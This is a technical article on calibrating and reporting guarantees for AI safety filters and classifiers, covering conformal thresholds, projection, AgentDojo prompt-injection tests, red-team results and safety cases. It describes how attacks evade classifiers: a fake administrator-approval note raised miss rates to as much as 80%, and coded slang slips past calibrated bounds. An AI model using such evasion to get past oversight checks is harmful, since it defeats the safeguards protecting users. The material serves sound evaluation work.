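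Even with perfect labels, 5% is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. A sample with few low scores gives a threshold that is too high. With 99 violations, the miss rate in use exceeds 5% after about 44% of calibrations, and exceeds 9% after about one in 20. To make a claim about one particular threshold, a developer can set τ at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. The miss rate is then below 5% with 96% confidence, but the filter blocks more outputs.

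The figure is also an average over violations. Suppose the classifier catches every violation except the 5% that use a coded slang. The 5% bound holds, but anyone who writes in that slang gets past the classifier every time. A developer can calibrate separately for each known kind of violation, but this requires enough examples of each and doesn't help with kinds nobody has thought of.

### How much calibrated filters block

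Ray calibrated the 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a test suite for hijacking attacks on AI agents. The instructions comprised 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Each round used half the data for calibration, which included only 17 or 18 violations, so with a 5% target all 23 judges blocked everything.

With a 10% target, Ray's reference judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78% of user tasks. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of violations, but Ray does not count the target as met because the upper confidence bound was 26.4%. Of the 92 combinations of four targets and 23 judges, 24 blocked everything and only 26 had an upper bound at or below the target. The samples are small, and the results mainly show how much data calibration needs.

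A filter can block far fewer harmless outputs when violations are easy to recognise. On 60 tool calls that Ray put together, four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model all kept the average miss rate below the 10% target. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did this by blocking every call, and the 3-billion-parameter model blocked 58% of compliant calls. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters blocked only 3% and 4% of compliant calls, respectively.

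A classifier's results on one kind of violation may not carry over to another. Ray ran Llama-Guard-3 at its built-in threshold, and it missed 15% of violations among the 60 tool calls and 46% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. Part of the 46% miss rate may reflect the test, because some of the attackers' goals look harmless unless you know who wrote them. But an instruction to send someone a file need not contain any of the harmful content that Llama-Guard-3 learned to recognise.

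*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares how conservative three filters with the same bound are. The researchers simulated a ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed obstacle. The filter's only input is a latent, a list of numbers into which a neural network compresses the camera images and the ball's motion. The filter brakes the ball if an action looks likely to cause a collision. In the first design, the latent comes from the network that the planner uses to predict what will happen next. In the second, the researchers also trained that network on safety labels. In the third, they trained a separate network on safety labels alone.

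They calibrated each filter to miss 2% of hazardous actions, using 598 hazards and thus the 11th-lowest score.

| Source of the latent | Hazards missed | Hazards due to the obstacle missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's network | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Planner's network, also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

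All three filters were calibrated to miss about 2% of hazards and did so, but the first two blocked about twice as many safe actions as the third. The first filter also missed 15.3% of the hazards that the obstacle caused. The researchers tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the obstacle stood, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. It classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair, so it was effectively insensitive to the obstacle's position. Its overall bound on missed hazards still held because most hazards were collisions with walls.

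Mootz and colleagues also measure how many safe actions a filter must block when it relies on a given latent. They group similar latents and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block all of these to catch every hazard in the data. These actions made up 96% to 97% of safe actions for the planner's latent and 44% to 46% for the separate safety network. Finer cells give lower figures, and a classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so the figures are useful for comparing latents, but some filters could block fewer safe actions.

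Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. With the third design, it still reached 72%, and collisions fell to about 7%. The first two designs reduced collisions to 4% or less, partly because they stopped the ball so often that it reached only 39% and 32% of the goals, respectively.

### When blocking changes what happens next

An AI agent may take dozens of steps, and a miss at any step can do harm. Ray divides the target by the number of steps. For a 5% chance of harm over 20 steps, each step gets a target of 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration violations. A developer can avoid the division by calibrating on whole runs, but the recorded runs must then be exchangeable with the runs in deployment.

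A filter can undermine this condition by blocking an output, because the block can change what the system does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a filter and receive identical scores from the classifier. After a block, one stops and the other tries a new violation. The second needs more blocking to stay safe, but no amount of data recorded without the filter can reveal this.

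A filter with memory of earlier steps can also block fewer compliant proposals than a fixed threshold. In a small two-step simulation with a 5% limit on unsafe runs, Ray calculated that the best filter with memory would block an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.

Ray then ran a real agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. Without a filter, 4.7% of the attacks succeeded. A filter based on a 3-billion-parameter judge cut this to 0.4%, but it also blocked 78% of all tool calls and reduced task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter filter blocked 12% of calls and let 3.2% of attacks succeed, a drop from 4.7% that could be due to chance. In one group of 560 tasks, no attack succeeded with or without a filter, but the heavier filter reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%.

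In a repeat with 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the heavier filter and five succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but the unfiltered agent fell for 45 attacks on these tasks the first time and 38 the second, so some of the five may be ordinary variation between runs.

### When someone attacks the classifier

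An attacker can make a classifier miss more violations than it did in calibration by changing how they look to it. Ray added a short note to each of the 35 attackers' goals, claiming that an administrator had already approved it. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges, including Gemma-2-9B, where it rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. Results for the other three were inconclusive, though the miss rate fell for two of them, both Claude models.

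Ray proves that if an attack can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the chance of harm in a run of H steps is at most the calibrated target plus H·η. A developer can compensate by subtracting η from the target for each step. But this requires a proven limit on η for every permitted attack and every threshold, and an experiment measures only the attacks that were tried. For the eight affected judges, η is probably at least as large as the increase Ray measured. Subtracting 20 points or more from a 5% target makes it negative, so the procedure again blocks everything.

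### Guarantees about other quantities

Some methods limit false blocks instead of misses. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) check a language model's text after every token. They define the value V of an unfinished answer as the probability that the unfiltered model would complete it safely. Their filter rejects any next token that would bring V below a threshold c, and draws another.

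If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that the filter disturbs an answer that would have been safe is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

For p = 0.9, this is about 1.2% when c = 0.1 and 11% when c = 0.5. The proof works because the average of V over the model's next token equals its current value, so V seldom gets very low during an answer that will end safely.

The corresponding guarantee on safety is much weaker. The filtered model is at least as safe as the original, and it completes any answer safely with probability at least c. If c = 0.1, this lower bound allows up to 90% of answers to break the policy. Both guarantees also assume that the filter knows V exactly. A real system estimates V with a small classifier, which can invalidate the proof, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate c on answers that were safe without the filter. This restores the limit on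 needless interventions but doesn't limit how many unsafe answers the filter misses. If all the candidate tokens fail the check, the system uses the one with the highest estimate, even though that estimate is below c.

In one test, the share of harmless answers rose from 84% to 93.5% when the filter was allowed to disturb up to 45% of safe answers. Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the value classifier's training data and judged these results, so another judge might find a smaller improvement.

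In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) study how far a filter has to change an image generator's behaviour. They measure the change in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a prompt's images have an average risk score of 0.5 and the developer wants 0.05, the distribution of images must change by at least 0.45 in total variation. Prompts whose images already average below 0.05 need no change.

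Their system therefore rewrites only risky prompts, searching for a similar prompt with a lower risk. A vision-language model then scores the resulting image. The system left 97.7% of 3,000 harmless prompts unchanged. On a set of unsafe prompts, two separate detectors flagged 4% of the images generated with the system, compared with 51% of those generated without it.

The check applies to each image, and Lee and colleagues state that it is "not a distributional guarantee". For 3.6% of prompts, no image passed within the allowed number of attempts, and the system released the last image anyway. These failed images may account for many of those that the detectors flagged. Replacing them with a fixed refusal would show how many flagged images had passed the check.

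*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If each response independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 are all safe. The method predicts such a number from the prompt alone. It calibrates the predictions on other prompts, each sampled a limited number of times, and corrects for those that produced no unsafe response before sampling stopped.

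A developer could use the result to limit how often a user may press "regenerate". The 90% is an average over prompts, so the bound could be wrong every time for one prompt in ten. The formal guarantee also subtracts a margin for the size of the calibration sample. By the published formula, this margin is at least 14.5 percentage points with 1,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, so a nominal 90% becomes at most 75.5%.

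### Which guarantees survive projection

Ray and Mootz and colleagues calibrate filters that block an action or replace it with a fixed response, such as braking. If a filter refuses every rejected draft, it releases a violation only when the generator drafts one and the classifier misses it, which is exactly the case the conformal bound covers.

With redrawing, the bound survives in a weaker form if the number of attempts is limited. Let v be the share of drafts that break the policy, m the miss rate on them, and K the maximum number of drafts per prompt. Imagine that the system always makes all K drafts, even when it needs only the first. Each draft has a chance v·m of being a violation that the classifier accepts, so the chance that at least one of them is such a violation is at most

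K·v·m

With v = 10%, m = 5% and K = 10, the bound is 5%, ten times the rate with refusal. In the earlier example where most violations came from a tenth of the prompts, the rate after ten attempts was nearly 4%. The bound requires each new draft to come from the same distribution as the first, so it no longer applies if the generator receives the classifier's reason for rejecting the last draft.

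The conformal bound doesn't apply to drafts that projection alters. A successful projection ends with a score below τ, so the classifier misses every output altered this way that still breaks the policy. Mootz and colleagues face a similar problem with planners. They calibrated on random actions and left extending the bound to actions chosen by a planner for future work.

Other guarantees still hold. If a program can check a policy exactly, a replacement is as safe as an approved original because the program checks both in the same way. The limit on needless interventions in value-filtered decoding also holds, because it depends only on what the generator would have written without the filter. The total-variation result applies to any method of changing a generator, but it gives the smallest change needed for a given reduction in risk, not the largest risk that could remain.

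The bound on the number of safe responses can cover a system with projection if the developer calibrates it on the complete system. Davidov and colleagues treat the generator as a black box and allow each response to depend on earlier ones. But a separate judge, not the filter's own classifier, has to decide which responses are unsafe.

### Recalibrating on projected outputs

Collecting projected outputs that still break the policy and choosing a new threshold from their ranked scores does not work, because the outputs depend on the threshold. If projection stops just below 0.25, the remaining violations will score just below 0.25. Lowering τ to 0.20 would block every violation in the sample, but in use, projection would continue until the score fell below 0.20, and some of the new outputs would break the policy too.

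Conformal methods for choosing a threshold assume that a stricter threshold never turns a safe result into a violation. A filter that refuses outputs meets this condition, but projection may not, because a stricter threshold can make the search replace a harmless sentence with a harmful one that the classifier scores lower.

A second classifier that plays no part in the search avoids this problem. The developer first fixes the generator, the projection method, the first classifier and its threshold. The remaining steps are:

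1. Run the system on a fresh random sample of prompts, and keep one altered output per prompt.
2. Have people judge these outputs against the policy, without seeing any scores.
3. Score the violations with the second classifier, and set its threshold with the same ranking rule.
4. In use, replace any altered output that reaches this threshold with the fallback.

With 99 such violations and a 5% target, the second classifier misses, on average, at most 5% of the violations that remain after projection, as long as the prompts in use resemble the sample. When the second classifier rejects an output, the system must return the fallback and stop. If it instead searches again until the classifier accepts an output, the classifier becomes part of the search and the bound no longer holds.

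The bound would hold even if the second classifier made the same errors as the first. But such a classifier would give many of the remaining violations low scores, so the calibrated threshold would also be low, and the filter would reject most harmless altered outputs. The developer therefore has to measure the false-block rate on altered outputs too.

Collecting the violations may take the most work. If a fifth of altered outputs still break the policy, reviewers have to read about 495 altered outputs to find 99 violations. If only one in 100 does, they have to read about 9,900. In that case, it may take less work to leave out the second classifier and calculate an upper bound on the violation rate directly. The developer has to repeat the calibration after any change to the generator, the projection method, the first classifier or its threshold.

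## Stating a claim that the evidence supports

A reader can check a claim about a test that found no violations only if the developer publishes the numbers behind it. Kaur reviewed nine public reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For yes-or-no measures of harm, she found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials (presumably Anthropic's count of 4 in 328 prompts for Claude 2). None of the nine reports gave enough information to judge how independent the trials were. Kaur describes the review as preliminary, and the newest report it covers dates from May 2025.

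### What to report, and in what order

A report is easiest to check if it follows the order of the work:

1. The policy and the threat: the written rule, and whether the claim covers ordinary users, attackers or both.
2. The plan: what counts as one trial, how many trials to run, and the highest acceptable bound, all fixed before the test starts.
3. The system: the versions of the generator, classifier and fallback, the threshold, and what the filter does with a rejected draft.
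4. The scorer: who or what judged the outputs, and its sensitivity.
5. The counts: violations among the drafts before projection, and among the released outputs afterwards.
6. The upper confidence bound, with its confidence level and any corrections for sensitivity and clustering.
7. The false-block rate.
8. The uses covered: where the inputs came from, and which languages, products and kinds of user the test left out.

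Much of this list comes from Kaur's reporting template, which has 22 fields to fill in for each model and each category of harm. Kaur designed it for tests of AI models in general, so the developer of a filtered system has to add fields for the scorer's sensitivity, the filter's threshold and the false-block rate.

Kaur requires violations and trials to be counted in the same unit. This is easy to get wrong when a filter redraws rejected drafts. If 1,000 requests produce 1,400 drafts, the developer still releases only 1,000 outputs. Dividing by the number of drafts would give a bound of 0.21% instead of 0.30%.

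The template also includes a positive control, which means running the same test on a system known to have the problem. For a filter, the simplest control is to score the drafts before projection. If those contain no violations either, the clean result doesn't show whether the filter works.

For a red-team campaign, the control could be a copy of the filter with a known hole. Suppose a campaign breaks a faulty filter 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one campaign fails to break the filter being tested, the odds that the filter is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. If the campaign would break an acceptable filter 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against those models.

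Kaur also wants developers to publish their plan, including the decision rule, before they decide whether to release the system. Otherwise they can redefine the harm or the target after seeing the results.

### Judging the bound against a tolerance

A bound of 1% may be fine for mild rudeness but unacceptable for instructions that could kill someone. The plan therefore needs a tolerance, the highest bound the developer will accept.

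*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* includes a test of an evaluator that looks for faults in the components of a simulated decision system. The evaluator is not a content filter, but the same statistics apply. It raised no false alarms on 20 healthy components, which gave a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on its false-alarm rate. The researchers had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand, so the evaluator passed.

This rule allowed no false alarms, because even one among the 20 components would have raised the bound to 21.6%, above the 20% limit. An evaluator with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have failed almost two times in three. With fewer than 14 components, even a perfect result would have failed. A developer can do these calculations before the test and choose a sample size that gives a good system a reasonable chance of passing.

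The researchers could have quoted a smaller upper bound on the false alarm rate. They had tested the components under up to three levels of demand, and none of the 54 combinations produced a false alarm, which gives a bound of 5.4%. They reported this figure only as a description and kept the component as the unit for the decision, as planned.

The paper also reports that four of the 24 components never produced enough data, so the 13.9% doesn't cover them. It recommends publishing how many cases the researchers scheduled, how many qualified and how many they scored. In a test of a filter, the missing cases might be timeouts, empty answers or texts that reviewers couldn't judge.

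The researchers list a conclusion that each kind of result does not support. The false-alarm bound, for instance, does not show that the evaluator has a false-alarm rate of 5%, though anyone who misreads "95% confidence" is likely to think so. They suggest pairing every headline claim with the nearest claim that the evidence does not support, which is a good habit for filter tests too.

### Two worked claims

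The table describes two tests. The toxicity test resembles the published one for Constrained Discrete Diffusion. The pharmacy assistant is invented.

| | Toxicity test | Pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | No toxic text | Never tell a customer what dose of a medicine to take |
| Trials | 1,000 continuations of toxic openings | 3,000 requests from different customers, drawn at random from June's logs |
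| Filter | Alters a draft until it scores within 0.25 | Refuses any draft at or above the threshold |
| Scorer | The filter's own classifier | People who don't see the filter's verdict |
| Sensitivity | Not measured | 0.9 |
| Violations before projection | 321 | 36 |
| Violations after projection | 0 | 0 |
| False blocks | Not measured | 54 of 2,964 compliant drafts (1.8%) |

The toxicity test supports this claim:

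> On 1,000 openings chosen for their toxicity, every released text scored 0.25 or lower on the filter's own classifier. Without projection, 32% scored above 0.25. We did not measure how many of the released texts people would call toxic.

The developer could also state with 95% confidence that, on such openings, projection fails to reach the accepted set less than 0.30% of the time. This adds useful information only if the program lacks a final check and a tested fallback.

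This test cannot rule out any rate of toxic outputs, even 100%, because the same classifier filtered the outputs and scored them. Any violation that remains is one the classifier had already accepted.

For the pharmacy assistant, 3,000 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.0998% on the rate of *detected* violations. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.11%, which supports this claim:

> Reviewers found no dosing advice in 3,000 responses to randomly chosen customer requests from June. Allowing for violations that reviewers miss, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1.1 in 1,000 such responses contain dosing advice. The filter blocked 1.8% of harmless drafts. We did not test the filter against people who try to defeat it.

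This calculation assumes the sensitivity is exactly 0.9. If the developer estimated it from 180 detections among 200 planted violations, allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the bound to about 0.145%.

The evidence does not support the similar claim that the filter stops all dosing advice. The filter stopped all 36 violations that reviewers found among the drafts, but that is a small sample. Even if reviewers recognise violations the filter accepts as easily as those it rejects, the filter could miss up to 8% of violations.

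The wording has to change if the trials were clustered. Suppose the 3,000 responses came from 300 customers, with ten responses each. A developer who doesn't know how alike one customer's responses are can safely count only 300 trials, which raises the bound to 1.1%. If detected violations for the same customer had a correlation of 0.1 in earlier data, the bound is about 0.16%. Either way, the developer should write "ten responses to each of 300 customers" in the claim, so that readers don't think the test covered 3,000 separate cases.

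If attackers are in scope, the developer needs another test and another sentence. Suppose 20 independent teams each spend 40 hours trying to get dosing advice, and all of them fail:

> Twenty teams each spent 40 hours trying to obtain dosing advice, and none succeeded. With 95% confidence, a similar team would succeed less than 14% of the time.

The 14% and the 0.11% measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The word "similar" also matters, because the result doesn't cover a team with more time or a technique invented after the test.

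### How developers word near-zero results

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents cause while carrying out office tasks, handles a zero count well. When an agent caused no damage in eight runs of a task, the results table lists the count as 0/8, the 95% interval as 0 to 36.9%, and the status as "no damage observed". This caution makes sense because the same agent caused damage in 4 of 16 runs of another task, and an agent with that failure rate would get through eight runs without damage about 10% of the time.

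AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Anthropic ran the agent in 129 browser scenarios and allowed the attacker ten attempts at each. A program checked whether the attack had worked.

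Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when Opus 5 used extended thinking and in 15 when it didn't. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, they succeeded in none. Anthropic writes that "across all 129 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5", which is a fair description. Anthropic also reports the number of attempts, the type of scorer, and the counts with and without safeguards.

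The table gives no upper bound, but zero breaches in 129 scenarios implies a bound of 2.3% of scenarios. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower it to 0.23%, but attempts at the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. With auto mode on, the previous model, Opus 4.8, had one breached scenario, which gives a bound of 3.6%, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance. The bound also covers only scenarios like these, which Anthropic selected so that the agent would always see the attack. The table doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless actions.

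Press coverage can overstate such a result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the 129 scenarios correctly, but its headline suggests that an entire class of attack may be solved. The security expert Schneier (2026) is more careful in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He writes that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

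Anthropic's own results support that distinction. In coding tests with some of the safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario breached Opus 5 in 4 of 40 scenarios. Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied even more between uses. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed, but when the model operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts gave the attacker a 57.1% chance of success even with safeguards. A claim of "0% in 200 attempts" would have been misleading without the word "coding".

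Another result in the Opus 5 card is harder to interpret. On single harmful requests about child safety, the model without its production safeguards gave a harmless response 100.00% of the time. The table gives neither the number of responses nor a margin of error for this score. It omits the margin of error for every score of exactly 100% or 0%, perhaps because the usual formula gives zero when all results are the same.

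Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.95% ± 0.05% on the same test, which implies a sample of roughly 1,500 to 10,000 responses, depending on what the margin represents. If the sample for Opus 5 was similar in size and the responses were independent, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses would be between 0.03% and 0.2%. Readers shouldn't have to work out this bound themselves. The 100.00% also doesn't cover longer conversations, where Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in only 86% of the child-safety tests without a system prompt.

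Anthropic reports both the effort spent attacking its cybersecurity safeguards and the results. One outside company spent about 100 hours and completed one of the example tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Another spent about 16 hours and found nothing. A third ran an automated attacker with 150 attempts per task, also without success. Anthropic adds that it does "not expect our classifiers to be perfectly robust", a caution against treating the failed attacks as proof that the safeguards can't be broken. It would help to know how many tasks there were.

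A developer can compare two models instead of claiming zero violations. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This discloses that Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of them. But the figures cover only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers, so they don't show how often the complete system fails.

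More refusals could simply mean that the model has become less willing to help. OpenAI addresses this in its safety overview by claiming that Astra handles unsafe requests better and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anyone reporting on a filter should give both results, with the counts.

### Using the bound in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The bound from a test with zero violations supports one of the smaller claims.

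If the company in the pharmacy example receives a million requests a month, a rate of 0.11% would mean 1,100 responses with dosing advice. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the advice would be wrong, how many customers would follow it, and whether a pharmacist would notice. The filter test measures none of these, so each needs its own evidence.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case about an AI assistant that could help amateurs cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the expected harm from the assistant stays below a threshold. To support it, the developer has a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many answers each member obtains over time. A second model then uses these records to estimate how many real attackers would give up.

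The red-team results support the main claim only if several other claims hold. The requests must represent what attackers would need, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use. The red team must be more competent than the amateurs, well equipped and motivated to succeed. The AI model must behave the same way in the test as in real use. If any of these claims is false, the results may understate the risk, however many hours the red team spent.

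If the pharmacy's safety case needs both the 0.11% bound for customers and the 14% bound for attackers, each with 95% confidence, the chance of getting at least one false bound could be as high as 10%. Other evidence, such as a code review or an expert's opinion, has no agreed numerical weight. Kaur would like to calculate a limit on how much each kind of evidence can contribute, but she hasn't worked out how to combine such limits and isn't sure the idea would work in real safety cases.

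*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist of defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. One item is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. A safety case would fail this check if it counted "violations" as outputs above the classifier's threshold and then concluded that the system doesn't violate the policy. Another item is whether the developer has looked for evidence against the claim.

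### What to count after release, and when to reopen the claim

The claim about the pharmacy assistant covers only requests from June and one version of the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that a safety case must address risk throughout a system's life, so the developer has to keep collecting evidence after release.

The most useful count comes from having people review a random sample of released outputs in the same way as in the original test. The developer should keep planting known violations in the sample. If reviewers read 300 responses a week and the true rate is 0.11%, they have a 26% chance of finding at least one violation in any given week, so a single violation doesn't show that the rate has risen above the bound.

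However, one violation in 3,300 responses gives a bound of 0.16%, so the developer needs to correct the published figure of 0.11%. Two violations in the same week would be stronger evidence of a problem, since the chance of two is less than 4% even at the highest rate the original test allowed. The developer could decide in advance that two violations in a week will trigger a full investigation. If the true rate were a tenth of the bound, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 2% of years.

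The share of drafts that the filter blocks is also worth tracking because it can show that the inputs or the system have changed, though it can't reveal violations that the filter misses. In the original test, the filter blocked 90 of 3,000 drafts, or 3%. If the share rises to 6% or falls to 1%, the June sample may no longer represent current use, even if reviewers still find no violations.

A confirmed user complaint proves that a violation occurred, but it can't be used to calculate the bound because nobody knows how many other violations went unreported. The developer should find out whether the original test included similar requests. If it didn't, the claim has to exclude them until a new test covers them. The same applies to a jailbreak that a red team finds after release. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which is a good way to check that they still fail,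 but a clean result can't lower the bound for new attacks.

Any change to the system or the policy should reopen the claim automatically, and so should a new language, product or group of customers.

The developer also has to allow for the time it takes to respond. Clymer and colleagues assume that fixing a problem may take a month, so their safety case has to limit the risk a month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. Reviewers found dosing advice in 36 of the 3,000 drafts before projection, which suggests a rate of about 1.3% after correcting for their sensitivity. If the filter failed completely, the assistant would give dosing advice about 13,000 times in a month. If the company can't accept that, it needs to be able to detect the failure and switch off the assistant much sooner.
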